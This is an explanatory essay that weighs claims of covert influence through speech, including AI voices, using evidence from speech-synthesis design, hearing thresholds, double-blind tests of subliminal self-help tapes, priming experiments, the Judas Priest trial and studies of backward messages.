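# Evaluating claims of covert influence through AI speech

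## What a covert channel in speech would be

A covert influence channel is a way for speech audio to change what a person or a machine does without the listener noticing the signal or its effect. Companies sold self-help tapes that claimed to do this long before conversational AI existed. AI voices have revived the idea in two forms. Some people suspect that synthetic speech carries messages that influence human listeners without their awareness. Others worry about machines, because security researchers have made recordings that trigger commands on voice-controlled devices while people in the room hear only noise or nothing.

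A covert channel in speech needs a sender, a signal, a receiver and an effect. The sender is whoever or whatever produces the audio, with or without intent. The signal is a property of the sound that an instrument could in principle detect. The receiver is a person or a machine, and the effect is something the receiver would not have done without the signal.

A claim can sound complete and still lack most of this. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act, the accompanying briefings gave the example of an inaudible sound in a truck driver's cab that pushes the driver to drive longer than is safe. The example includes a receiver and an effect, but it identifies no actual sound, and nobody measured a real driver's hours. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) recounts the example and calls it purely hypothetical.

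### Three meanings of "subliminal"

Strictly, a subliminal signal is one that a person cannot consciously perceive. In practice, people use the word for three kinds of signal, each of which requires different evidence: one that nobody can hear, one that people hear but do not understand, and one that people hear plainly without recognising its influence.

One possible covert channel is a sound too faint or too high-pitched for people to hear. Bermúdez and colleagues describe a test for human receivers that rests on two thresholds. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is strong enough to affect behaviour, and the subjective threshold when the person is aware of having perceived it. Subliminal stimuli lie between the two. A sound below both thresholds by definition does not affect behaviour, so a claim of covert influence needs evidence both that the sound was inaudible and that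 people exposed to it behaved differently from people who were not.

The thresholds also vary, because sensitivity differs between people and changes with a person's tiredness and attention. People also differ in how sure they want to be before they report having perceived something. Whether a sound is inaudible therefore depends on the listener and the occasion as well as the recording, and the same sound can be subliminal for one person in a room and obvious to another.

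The effects of this kind that researchers have found are small. In one experiment that Bermúdez and colleagues cite, drivers received information about their energy use through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. They drove more economically on the routes with feedback, including drivers who said they had not been aware of the vibrations. The experiment used touch rather than sound, and its result is slightly at odds with the other research the paper summarises, in which the effects of subliminal stimuli tend to vanish within about a tenth of a second and seem able to trigger only actions the person already intended.

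Speech that people hear but do not understand is different, though researchers also call it subliminal. Daltrozzo, Signoret and colleagues (2011), in *Subliminal Semantic Priming in Speech*, played French speakers a very quiet word, followed it with a louder word or a made-up one, and timed how long they took to decide whether the louder item was a real word. In checks afterwards, participants could tell the quiet sound from silence about 87% of the time. When they had to say whether it was a word or a made-up word, they scored 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The design required participants who could detect the sound, so the title's "subliminal" refers to their failure to identify it.

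The slower half of the participants, 12 people, responded 48 milliseconds sooner when the quiet word was related in meaning to the louder one (1,105 against 1,153 milliseconds). The faster half showed no difference. The researchers had predicted this split, reasoning that spoken words take time to process, so they did not simply pick out the pattern afterwards. But according to *The direction of masked auditory category priming*, Kouider and Dupoux masked speeded-up words with other speech and found an effect of meaning only when the words were easier to hear, not when they were hard to hear. Even the favourable result was a change in the speed of a button press a moment later, not in anyone's purchases or opinions.

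Speech that people hear but do not understand is a more serious concern when machines are listening. A hidden command is audio that a machine treats as an instruction but that people nearby do not hear or do not understand. If they hear it, the command stays covert because they do not understand it, and it works without anyone understanding it unconsciously.

Unnoticed influence can also occur in speech that the listener hears perfectly well. Someone might follow a recommendation because the voice sounded warm, and later give quite different reasons for the choice. Bermúdez and colleagues propose a broad definition of "subliminal" that includes such cases. It covers any technique where the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions. They argue, probably rightly, that the narrow definition misses most of the AI-driven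 persuasion that ethicists worry about. But the broad definition doesn't specify what kind of signal to look for, and it could also cover plenty of ordinary advertising, which works in ways its audience could not explain. They reply that a "technique" must produce the unawareness predictably, and that the law bans only harmful distortions of behaviour. That may be enough for regulation, but the definition is too loose for weighing evidence. An experiment showing that tone of voice shifts choices would count as proof of "subliminal" AI speech, which many readers would take to mean hidden words.

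The EU's AI Act bans certain harmful uses of subliminal techniques without defining the term. The European Commission's guidelines explain it, although the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that they are non-binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines describe auditory subliminal messages as sounds or words, played at low volume or masked by other sounds, that are within the range of hearing but escape conscious notice. Ultrasound does not fit that description. Unnoticed influence can fall under separate wording in the same article, which covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the ban can apply even where nobody intended the effect. The ban is not evidence that masked messages work, since legislators can prohibit something as a precaution.

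### How software makes speech

Whether an AI voice could carry something besides its words depends partly on how the software produces the sound. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes text-to-speech, the older and still very common method, as a chain of components. A front-end turns written text into a speakable form, so "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts what the speech should sound like. Its output is usually either a mel spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each frequency band from moment to moment, or a string of audio tokens, which are numbered codes for short slices of sound. Finally, a waveform generator converts this output into the signal a loudspeaker plays.

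Text does not fully specify how to say a sentence. A person can stress any of the three words in "I like apples", for example. Some speech systems learn an average way of speaking, which can sound flat. Newer ones choose at random from the many ways a person might say the sentence, so the same text produces different audio each time. A change in prosody (the pitch, pace, loudness and tone of speech, rather than its words) between two renderings is therefore normal and is not a sign of a message.

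Text-to-speech systems can also depart from the script. King reports that some skip or repeat words, stop before the end of the text, or append "extraneous speech-like sounds". The standard remedy is to run the output through a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text or a device command, and filter out the bad samples. King says developers rarely report doing this. He adds that all synthetic speech contains telltale artefacts, audible or not, and that software for detecting fake voices relies on them. A machine may therefore find something in an AI voice that a person may not, but such an artefact is not a covert channel, since it doesn't change how anyone acts.

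Many voice assistants put text-to-speech at the end of a longer chain. A recogniser transcribes the user, a text model writes a reply, and text-to-speech reads the reply aloud. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. End-to-end models instead take in sound and generate sound directly, without a separate transcription step. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, write the differences between speech models as probabilities:

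- Text-to-speech models p(speech | text), the probability of a stretch of sound given some text.
- A model of speech and text together has p(text, speech), the probability of the two occurring jointly.
- A pure speech model has p(speech), the probability of the sound alone.

The last of these has no text for the sound to match. The model has learnt which slices of sound tend to follow which, from recordings that may hold breaths, laughter, room noise and other voices as well as words. As Arora and colleagues point out, a speech waveform does not separate linguistic content from everything else, so an audio token can stand for a piece of a cough just as well as a piece of a vowel. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), on an early commercial end-to-end model, warns that generated audio may have properties "not captured in text", and therefore missing from a transcript, such as background noises,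 sound effects or an unexpected voice.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Many end-to-end systems produce text alongside the sound, or slightly ahead of it, and use the text to guide what they say. Arora and colleagues describe one, Mini-Omni, whose generated text steers the speech much as input text does in text-to-speech. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) mentions others, including Qwen3-Omni, that separate reasoning from producing sound. In such models, the text constrains the audio but doesn't fully determine it.

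Cascades also lose information from their input. *C3* (2025) notes that transcription removes intonation, so a user's sarcastic tone never reaches the text model. An end-to-end model receives the tone but may make little use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that one speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost the same as a matched cascade, while another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently. The paper concludes that current models retain the non-verbal features of speech but fail to use them. A claim that a tone of voice secretly steers an AI system therefore needs evidence that the tone changes the system's behaviour, because a model can retain the tone without using it.

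### What people hear and what machines measure

Acousticians set 0 decibels at roughly the quietest 1,000-hertz tone that a young person with undamaged hearing can detect. Near the threshold of hearing, a listener hears the same sound on some occasions and misses it on others, so researchers define the threshold as the level at which the listener responds a chosen share of the time. Young people can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), and older people usually hear less of that range. Sound above 20 kHz is called ultrasound.

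Background noise raises the level a sound must reach to be heard. A faint scratching that someone can just hear at 10 decibels in a quiet room might need to reach 26 decibels when a vacuum cleaner is running. The 16-decibel difference is the amount of masking. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency, which is why other voices can make a quiet voice inaudible. Ordinary audio compression saves space by leaving out components that masking would keep listeners from hearing, so it may also remove a covert signal that relies on masking.

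Speech recognisers have no such lower limit. The software receives sound as a list of numbers and converts it into features, such as the energy in each of several dozen frequency bands, recalculated many times a second. It then works out which words best fit those features. The bands of a mel spectrogram imitate how human hearing spaces out pitch, so people and machines agree on most ordinary speech, but they can still disagree. A disturbance that a person would never notice changes the numbers slightly, which can sometimes make the software choose a different word. Noise that means nothing to a person can also produce features that resemble a command. This mismatch makes hidden commands possible. It has no counterpart in a human listener, who uses the same ears and brain to detect speech and to understand it.

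A digital recording stores the height of the sound wave at regular intervals. Representing a wave takes at least two stored values per cycle, roughly one for the crest and one for the trough, so the highest frequency a recording can hold is half its sampling rate. King gives 24 kHz, or 24,000 values a second, as the now-standard rate for popular waveform generators. Audio sampled at that rate can carry nothing above 12 kHz, which is well within human hearing, so it cannot itself contain ultrasound. The sampling rate is therefore enough to reject a claim that such a voice file is sending ultrasonic orders to nearby phones.

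The 12 kHz ceiling only rules out higher frequencies in that file. The file could still contain a quiet or masked signal below 12 kHz, and audio sampled at 48 kHz can contain frequencies up to 24 kHz, a little beyond what people can hear. Faulty or modified playback equipment might also add sounds that were not in the file, but the speech model would not be their source.

### Engineered audio and ordinary output

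Most of the strong evidence for covert signals in sound comes from people who were trying to create them. An attacker picks a target system, tests audio against it and keeps what works, so the published recordings were selected for the effect they show. A voice assistant's speech when it reads out train times has not been selected this way. Companies do choose and train voices that listeners respond well to, but this favours qualities that people can plainly hear. Those qualities could influence listeners without their noticing the influence, but this kind of selection is unlikely to produce hidden commands.

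When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o, it similarly separated deliberate impersonation, where someone supplies a clip of a person's voice and asks the model to speak in it, from rare cases in testing where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. These cases show that ordinary output can contain things nobody asked for, but they do not show covert influence, since a user could hear the voice change and OpenAI reported no hidden effect on what users did.

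A successful attack shows that a particular recogniser, under particular conditions, will act on a sound that people miss. It provides very little evidence about what AI voices emit in normal use. To show that ordinary AI speech carries a covert signal, somebody would have to record everyday speech from a model, find the signal in it, and show that listeners or devices behave differently when the signal is removed. Even if a thorough search of everyday AI speech found nothing, the same recogniser would still be vulnerable to a recording built to fool it.

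## Subliminal self-help tapes under double-blind test

In 1957 James Vicary, a New York market researcher, announced that he had raised sales at a New Jersey cinema by flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen too briefly for the audience to see. He put the increases at about 58% for popcorn and 18% for Coca-Cola. Other researchers tried to repeat the result and failed. In 1962 Vicary admitted that the experiment was "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*.

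Vicary's story still affected what people thought they felt. *Subliminal Self-Help* (US National Academies, 1991) describes a test that the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran in 1958. On a popular Sunday night programme, the broadcaster told viewers about Vicary's result and announced its own test, without revealing the message. It then flashed "Phone Now" 352 times. Telephone company records showed no increase in calls. But nearly 500 viewers sent letters, and almost half described feeling that they had to do something. Many of the writers had felt an urge to eat or drink, which matched Vicary's message rather than the one on the screen.

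By the 1980s companies were selling subliminal messages on audio cassettes, and Americans spent an estimated $50 million on these tapes in 1987. One of them, *Building Self-Confidence*, cost $12.95 and played an hour of ocean surf and gulls. According to the maker's brochure, the waves masked sentences such as "I am a secure person", each repeated hundreds of times. Another company's catalogue listed more than 100 programs, including ones to cure acne, improve bowling and restore hearing.

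### Whether the tapes held any speech

In 1988 the psychologist Philip Merikle tested whether subliminal self-help tapes contained any signal. As the National Academies recount, he made about 40 spectrograms from four tapes by four companies, and none showed the patterns of speech. But a spectrogram can miss a voice that is 10 to 20 decibels weaker than the sound covering it, and human hearing may be better at detecting one. Merikle therefore also asked people to compare two cassettes that, according to the manufacturer, were identical except that only one held messages. Over repeated trials, they could not reliably tell the cassettes apart.

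Merikle concluded from a handful of cassettes that the widely sold tapes held no messages that could conceivably influence behaviour. That is a broad conclusion from so small a sample, and the National Academies accept that other products might contain something detectable. His checks also affect how to interpret every later experiment on commercial tapes. A tape with no message will fail any test, so its failure is good evidence about the product but only weak evidence about what a properly made masked message could do.

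### Separating the message from the label

Satisfied customers cannot show that a tape works, because they know what it is supposed to do. To avoid this problem, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, swapped the labels on some tapes. They ran the same experiment three times, with a total of 237 people who wanted the improvement the tapes promised. Participants used a commercial memory or self-esteem tape for a month, following the maker's recommendations. Some who thought they had a memory tape had a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. The experiments were double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the staff dealing with them knew who had which tape.

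| | Self-esteem messages on the tape | Memory messages on the tape |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-esteem label** | Expects better self-esteem; message matches | Expects better self-esteem; message is about memory |
| **Memory label** | Expects better memory; message is about self-esteem | Expects better memory; message matches |

Suppose the researchers want to know what the hidden messages do to self-esteem. Let SS, SM, MS and MM stand for the average gain on a self-esteem test in the four groups, where the first letter gives the label and the second the content. Then:

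- Effect of content = (SS + MS)/2 − (SM + MM)/2
- Effect of label = (SS + SM)/2 − (MS + MM)/2

Each half of the content formula contains one group that expected better self-esteem and one that expected a better memory, so any effect of expectation adds equally to both halves and cancels out. In the label formula, the effect of the messages cancels out in the same way. If every tape had been correctly labeled, only the SS and MM groups would exist, and a difference between them could come from the messages, from belief in them, or from both.

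After a month, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. Average scores for both memory and self-esteem had risen, whichever tape people had used. More than a third of participants believed they had improved in the way described on the label.

The National Academies describe the first of the three runs in more detail. The researchers recruited through newspaper advertisements, to attract the kind of people who would buy such tapes, and tested everyone's memory and self-esteem on the first day. The memory and self-esteem tapes both played classical music, supposedly with suggestions behind it. Half the participants got a correctly labelled tape, a quarter got a memory tape labelled as a self-esteem tape, and a quarter got a self-esteem tape labelled as a memory tape. They listened daily for five weeks. The tapes had no appreciable effect on any measure. Yet about half of those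 who thought they had the self-esteem tape said their self-esteem had risen, whichever tape they had, and about half of those with a memory label said their memory had improved.

Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says* reported that there were 14 tests and that people with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as people with "memory" tapes to credit the tape with better self-esteem. George Thompson, who defended the products, told the newspaper that most people who use them feel they are effective. The experiment partly supports him, since about half of the participants felt that way, but they did so just as often when the box held the wrong tape.

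Greenwald and colleagues describe the general rise in scores as a nonspecific placebo effect, meaning that using any tape helped because people expected it to. Their design cannot establish this, because everyone in the table used a tape and there is no comparison with people who spent the month without one. People often do better on a memory test the second time because they have had practice. Those who answer an advertisement about self-esteem may be at a low point, and would then tend to return to their usual level even without a tape.

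### Comparisons with people who had no tape

Two other experiments included a group without tapes. Merikle and Skanes (1992), in *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, tested weight-loss tapes on overweight female students and staff who believed the tapes might work. One group used tapes bought from a manufacturer, another used comparable placebo tapes, and a third used none. The researchers weighed everyone once a week for five weeks. All three groups lost about the same amount of weight on average.

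Neither the hidden messages nor believing in them added to the weight loss. Merikle and Skanes suggest that using the tapes may make people more conscious of their weight. But the people without tapes lost as much as the others, so the weekly weighing that everyone had seems a better explanation. A customer who bought such a tape and started weighing themselves every week could lose weight and sincerely recommend the tape.

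Froufe and Schwartz (2001), in *Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem*, got a different answer about belief. They assigned people in Spain at random to four groups:

- music with both audible and subliminal messages
- music with subliminal messages only
- music alone, which the listeners believed held subliminal messages
- no tape, only the questionnaires

Self-esteem scores rose by similar amounts in all three groups that listened to tapes for several days (p ≤ .003). The group without tapes showed no reliable improvement (p = .311). Froufe and Schwartz conclude that the tapes had only a placebo effect.

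The evidence against the hidden messages is stronger than the evidence for the placebo effect. The comparison with plain music tests the messages, and listeners to plain music improved about as much as listeners to the subliminal tape. Audible messages added nothing either, which makes it harder to argue that the subliminal ones failed only because they were slightly too quiet. The evidence for the placebo effect comes from testing each group separately, and one group's change can be statistically significant when another's is not, even if the two changes are not very different.

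The disagreement over placebo effects may be due to what the researchers measured. Expectations do not change the reading on a bathroom scale, but they could easily affect answers to a questionnaire about how someone sees themselves. Froufe and Schwartz acknowledge that their results conflict with other researchers' and describe the evidence on such tapes as meagre and inconsistent.

Tapes could also convince customers that they work without changing anything measurable. The National Academies point out that buying a tape is a decision to change, and that people who have played one daily for weeks will not want to admit they wasted their time. They compare a tape for becoming popular with spending an hour at the beach every day. Someone who does this for a month in order to make friends may well make some, but the beach will have contributed no more than the tape would have.

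### What a hidden word can do

People can take in some information without being aware of it. The best evidence comes from priming experiments, in which a word or picture (the prime) changes how someone responds to whatever comes next (the target). In a 1984 experiment that the National Academies describe, Cheesman and Merikle flashed the name of a colour, covered it with random letters, and then showed a patch of colour for people to name. People named the patch faster when the word matched it. The researchers varied the time between the word and the letters, and separately tested how well people could pick out the word from four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

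| Time before the covering letters | Correct choices among four words | Gain in naming speed from a matching word |
|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | 100% | about 95 milliseconds |
| 56 milliseconds on average | 66% | about 40 milliseconds |
| 30 milliseconds on average | 25% | under 10 milliseconds |

When a word appeared for 56 milliseconds, people said they could not see it and expected to score no better than chance. But they scored 66%, and the word affected them. At 30 milliseconds they did score at chance, and the effect nearly disappeared. Merikle therefore would not consider a tape capable of influencing anyone unless it contained a detectable signal.

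It is hard to prove that participants perceived nothing, since a score near chance may hide slight awareness. In *Do Subliminal Stimuli Enter the Mind Unnoticed*, Greenwald and Draine (1994) tried to solve this problem statistically. They showed students the word LEFT or a shortened RIGHT in one eye and a masking pattern in the other, and asked them to press a left or right key to report whether any word was there. For each student they computed D, the ability to detect a word, and I, the tendency to press the key on the side the word named. They then fitted the line I = a + bD, where a is the word's expected influence on someone whose detection score is zero. If a is reliably above zero, the word affects people who cannot detect it. Using data from 852 students in three experiments, they concluded that unnoticed words did influence the responses.

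Two years later Greenwald's team found a more dependable way to produce such effects. According to the University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), more than 300 volunteers sorted words as male or female names, or as pleasant or unpleasant. Just before each word, a prime flashed between two strings of consonants. When volunteers had to answer within about four-tenths of a second, they made many more mistakes if the prime belonged to the opposite category. A psychologist at Purdue University independently replicated the method.

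Greenwald, who had also led the tape experiments, set narrow limits on the finding. The prime had to come within a tenth of a second of the target, and its influence faded about as quickly, whereas Vicary had claimed an effect minutes after the flash. Greenwald also thought that even a two-word message such as "eat popcorn" was too complex for unconscious processing.

Masked speech has produced smaller and less consistent results. *Subliminal Speech Priming* (Kouider and Dupoux, 2005) found that the meaning of masked words had no effect when the words were hard to hear, but that repetition did. Participants responded faster to an audible word when it followed a masked version they had failed to identify, even if the two were in different speakers' voices. The masked word seems to have made that one word easier to recognise, and a message like "I am a secure person" would need to do much more.

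Daltrozzo and colleagues, who used very quiet words instead of masked ones, found nearly the reverse. The slower participants, whom a related word had helped, gained nothing when the same word came again. At normal volume, by contrast, repetition had helped a great deal in a separate group: people responded in 921 milliseconds on average to a repeated word and 1,092 to an unrelated one. Daltrozzo and colleagues also used the line-fitting method, and obtained

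speed-up in milliseconds = 29 − 120 × d′

where d′ measures how well someone could tell whether the quiet sound was a real word. Someone with no such ability (d′ = 0) should therefore respond 29 milliseconds faster after a related word.

Bermeitinger, Wentura and colleagues (2012), in *The direction of masked auditory category priming*, found the opposite effect in listeners who heard the prime poorly. They played 67 students a masked category name, such as "fruit", before a word such as "apple". On average, the students responded 6 milliseconds faster after a related category, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who were good at detecting the hidden words responded 19 milliseconds faster, while those who were poor at it, though still better than chance, responded 13 milliseconds slower. The two studies used different kinds of sound, so both results could be right, but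 an effect that can reverse from one procedure to another is a poor basis for a message meant to push listeners in a chosen direction.

### How long the effect lasts

Dupoux, de Gardelle and Kouider (2008), in *Subliminal speech perception and auditory streaming*, measured how quickly masked speech loses its influence. Comparisons between heard and unheard words are usually flawed because the heard words are also louder or longer. Dupoux and colleagues kept the strength of every sound the same in both conditions, but in one they added a delay of less than a millisecond between the two ears, which made the hidden word stand out from the masking noise. Priming disappeared after half a second without the delay, but was just as large at longer intervals with it. This difference therefore came from whether listeners noticed the word.

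Some subliminal effects in vision last much longer than a fraction of a second. Bar and Biederman (1998), in *Subliminal Visual Priming*, flashed pictures of objects so briefly that people could name only 13.5% of them. When the pictures were flashed again about 15 minutes later, people named 34.5%. Seeing a differently shaped object with the same name did not help, so the first flash had left a trace of the picture's appearance and not of its meaning. *Subliminal words durably affect neuronal activity* reports lasting changes in brain activity, recorded by electrodes inside the brain, after a masked word that people did not notice. However, recognising a picture of an object more easily does not make people want the object.

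### Shapes, rivals and soft drinks

Some experiments in vision come closer to persuasion. In *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*, Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) gathered the best of them to argue that sceptics had dismissed the subject too quickly. In one, people saw irregular shapes five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. Later they could not tell which shapes they had seen before, but when asked which of two they liked better, they picked the one they had been shown 60% of the time. In another, hidden words such as "cutthroat" made players more competitive in a game where they could cooperate or compete, but only if they were already inclined to compete.

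The experimenters had people sit at a set distance from a screen and look at the right place at the right moment, with few distractions. Epley and colleagues concede that such conditions are hard to reproduce in ordinary life and that the evidence for effects on behaviour "falls short of extraordinary". They also exclude self-help tapes and backward messages in music from their case, because they find the research against both convincing.

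Johan Karremans and colleagues (2006) tested something much closer to Vicary's claim. While participants did a visual task, the screen flashed either the brand name "Lipton Ice" or a meaningless string of similar letters 25 times. Participants then made a hypothetical choice between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. Those shown the brand name chose Lipton Ice more often and were more inclined to drink it, but only if they were thirsty. The flashes apparently influenced which drink thirsty people chose, rather than making them thirsty.

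In a later experiment, described by the British Psychological Society, Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed "7-Up" or "Nestea" for 17 milliseconds to some of their 173 students. Beforehand, they told half of those who would see a brand that a subliminal message was coming and that such messages can affect behaviour. The warning protected thirsty students from the influence. This is encouraging for people worried about hidden advertising, although the choice was again hypothetical.

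The effect may not be dependable even in thirsty people. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, tried to reproduce it with a familiar drink brand and a comparable made-up word. A first experiment with 230 people, some of them thirsty and some not, gave hints of the effect. Huestegge then tested 146 people who were all as thirsty as the researchers could make them, where the effect should have been strongest, and found none. A sample of that size could miss a small influence, but the result weakens the best evidence that an unseen brand name can change a choice. All of these drink experiments also used flashed words, so they can't support a claim about voices without an auditory counterpart.

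### Why priming does not add up to persuasion by sound

In most priming experiments, the participant already has a task, and the hidden word makes one response slightly faster or more likely. A self-help tape, by contrast, has to convey a sentence, change a belief or habit, and make the change last after the sound has stopped. The National Academies accept that unnoticed stimuli can affect simple laboratory tasks for a short time, but they found no theory or experiments to support the tapes' claims. *Building Self-Confidence* came with the promise that it would work while the buyer was driving or asleep, when a faint voice would get far less attention than it would from participants in a laboratory.

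A spoken word takes time to unfold, whereas a screen can show a whole word at once. Some tape makers sped up the voice to fit in more, until it became a high-pitched whine, and advertised as many as 100,000 suggestions an hour. Played one after another, each suggestion would last 36 milliseconds. When Bermeitinger and colleagues compressed the German word for "fruit" to a quarter of its normal length, it still lasted 264 milliseconds. A full sentence in about a seventh of that time could hardly be intelligible, even unconsciously. Playing many sentences at once would give each more time, but they would mask one another.

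The tape studies tested weeks of repeated listening and found no benefit from the messages. This counts against the most plausible argument for the tapes, which is that a message repeated hundreds of times an hour for a month might have a cumulative effect even if each repetition does almost nothing. The laboratory results do not exclude such accumulation. In the picture-naming experiment, an unnoticed stimulus left some trace for a quarter of an hour. But masked speech lost its effect within half a second, and none of these experiments showed that such effects build up into a change of attitude.

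If the commercial tapes contained no detectable speech, those studies did not really test whether effects accumulate. They would have shown only that one classical music tape improved memory no more than another after a month of listening. A fair test would use a masked voice that listeners have been shown to detect at better than chance without being able to say what it is, and would compare it with the same recording without the voice after weeks of use. Software can now generate masked speech far more cheaply than a cassette company could, but it doesn't improve the listener's hearing, so a synthetic voice would have to pass the same test.

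## The Judas Priest trial and backward messages

In the summer of 1990, a court in Reno, Nevada, considered whether a phrase hidden in a rock song had led two young men to attempt suicide. One day in December 1985, Raymond Belknap, 18, and James Vance, 20, spent several hours drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to *Stained Class*, a 1978 album by the British heavy metal band Judas Priest, and then attempted suicide together. Belknap died that day. Vance survived with severe injuries and died in 1988. The families sued the band and its label, CBS Records, for $6.2 million.

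According to Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?*, Vance first told the police only that he was unhappy with life, but within a couple of months he began to blame the band's lyrics. Lyrics were a weak basis for a lawsuit because a California appeals court had ruled, in a similar case against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, that the First Amendment protected his song's lyrics as free speech.

*The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (Solotaroff, 1990) describes how the families' lawyers came to look for hidden messages instead. They took advice from Wilson Bryan Key, who wrote bestselling books about subliminal advertising, and hired Bill Nickloff, a self-taught audio engineer who sold subliminal self-help tapes. Nickloff examined a CD of the album and reported that the words "do it" occurred seven times in the choruses of "Better by You, Better than Me". He thought someone had added them in a different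 voice from that of the singer, Rob Halford. The band replied that the sound was Halford breathing out over guitars and drums.

Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead, who heard the case without a jury, had ruled before the trial that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages. He reasoned that people cannot discuss or reject a message they don't know about, so it invades their privacy. The families therefore needed a message that the two men could not consciously hear. CBS's lawyer told Time that the subliminal argument was simply a way around the First Amendment. The alleged message, "do it," doesn't specify what to do, and the First Amendment would have protected any audible lyric that supplied the meaning. The families' lawyers therefore had to argue that the men were already suicidal and that the message prompted them to act.

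### What the judge decided

Whitehead ruled for the band in August 1990. Solotaroff's summary of the 68-page decision separates several questions that people often run together:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Had CBS altered the master tape? | No |
| Were the "do it" sounds on the record? | Yes, several of them |
| Did anyone put them there on purpose? | No |
| Did the two men perceive them unconsciously? | Yes |
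| Were the sounds enough to explain what the men did? | The families had not proved it |
| Can people unconsciously perceive backward messages? | No reason to believe so |

Accounts differ on why the band won. Vokey (2013), in the textbook chapter *Subliminal Messages*, attributes the verdict to the lack of evidence that the band had placed the phrase deliberately. Timothy Moore, a psychologist who testified for the defence, quotes the ruling in a 1996 Skeptical Inquirer article and emphasises causation. Whitehead wrote that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli "may precipitate conduct of this magnitude", and that the strongest evidence showed only "anxiety, distress or tension". He also found that other factors had put both men at high risk of suicide.

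Solotaroff summarizes both reasons. The lack of intent defeated the invasion of privacy claim, and the families had separately failed to prove causation. One of their lawyers, Vivian Lynch, objected that a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product without intending any harm. Even if she was right about the law, the families still had not proved causation.

The finding that the men unconsciously perceived the phrase is much weaker. Whitehead called the sounds subliminal because an ordinary listener could make them out only after someone had located, isolated and amplified them. As Moore points out, such sounds may be too weak to affect anyone. Neither side ran a test like Merikle's with the self-help tapes to see whether listeners could tell the chorus with the disputed sounds from the same chorus without them.

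### The argument that nobody can resist an unheard command

Howard Shevrin, a University of Michigan psychologist who had studied subliminal influence for more than 20 years, made the best case for the families. He argued that a subliminal command is especially powerful because people may mistake it for their own impulse, whereas they know that a command they consciously hear comes from outside and can refuse it. He also argued that a subliminal command could add to a disposition the person already has. According to Brannon and Brock's *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, he testified that the message "could have been a contributory cause".

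It is reasonable to think that people can more easily reject a command they know about, but this matters only if an unheard command exerts some force. People usually obey an order because of who gives it or what might happen if they refuse, and someone who has not noticed the order can't consider either. Moore similarly criticizes Shevrin for assuming that a phrase in the grammatical form of a command also has the psychological force of one. He adds that Shevrin's theory requires a suicidal person to need a trigger before acting, which research on adolescent suicide does not support.

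Before the trial, a defence lawyer asked Shevrin which experiments supported his opinion. Shevrin said there were hundreds, and the lawyer asked him to name one. He eventually mentioned three or four. According to Moore, none of them came close to showing that a subliminal command could change a person's motives.

The later soft-drink experiments fit Shevrin's idea a little better, since only thirsty people responded to the brand name, though that effect may not be reliable. Moore also argues that if Shevrin were right, self-help tapes should work, because their buyers already want to change. The tapes did not work, but they are a weak test of Shevrin's theory because they may have contained no detectable speech.

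Shevrin's theory also conflicted with the testimony of the families' other main witness, Susan Rusk, a guidance counsellor at Vance's school. She testified that Vance had told her in 1986 that the record gave the men a message to "just do it". If the men heard the phrase clearly enough to report it, it was not subliminal, and by Shevrin's account they could have resisted it. Whitehead nevertheless treated her testimony as support for unconscious perception. Shevrin noticed the problem and suggested that press reports might have influenced Rusk or that she was having trouble remembering the conversation.

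### What people can make out in backward speech

The families also claimed that *Stained Class* contained phrases that listeners could hear by playing it backwards. Preachers had been making similar claims about rock music for years. One of them, the Californian pastor Gary Greenwald (not the psychologist who tested the self-help tapes), held public meetings where he played records backwards. He said that listeners unconsciously understand the reversed words when the record plays normally, and that the words lead them into drugs and promiscuity.

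Vokey and Read (1985), in their original paper, also called *Subliminal Messages*, tested whether people can do this. They played 65 psychology students recordings of reversed speech with no music or other noise, which should have made any message easier to pick up than on a rock album. The students then made various judgements about the speech:

| Judgement about the reversed speech | Correct | Expected from guessing |
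|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker male or female? | 98.9% | 50% |
| Are two passages by the same man? | 78.5% | 50% |
| Is it English, French or German? | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Did the sentence contain this word? | 55.8% | 50% |
| Is it a question or a statement? | 52.1% | 50% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 44.8% | 50% |
| Would the sentence make sense forwards? | 45.2% | 50% |
| Which of five kinds of text is it? | 19.4% | 20% |

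The students judged voices well but meaning poorly. They answered the questions about the speaker's sex and the type of sentence together, on the same recordings, so they were evidently paying attention and could hear the speech well. In the last task, they sorted lines into nursery rhymes and Christian, satanic, pornographic and advertising texts, and did no better than chance.

Some of the scores differ slightly from what pure guessing would produce. The students recognised words slightly more often than they would have by chance, and Vokey and Read accept that people may occasionally work out a word. The two scores near 45% were reliably below chance, so something in the sound must have led students to wrong answers. In the sentence pairs with the same meaning, one sentence was active and the other passive, so they would have sounded different. This may have led students to think they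 also meant different things.

In another task, the students estimated how many words each reversed sentence contained. Their estimates followed the number of syllables more closely than the number of words, as one would expect if they were counting breaks in the sound without understanding it.

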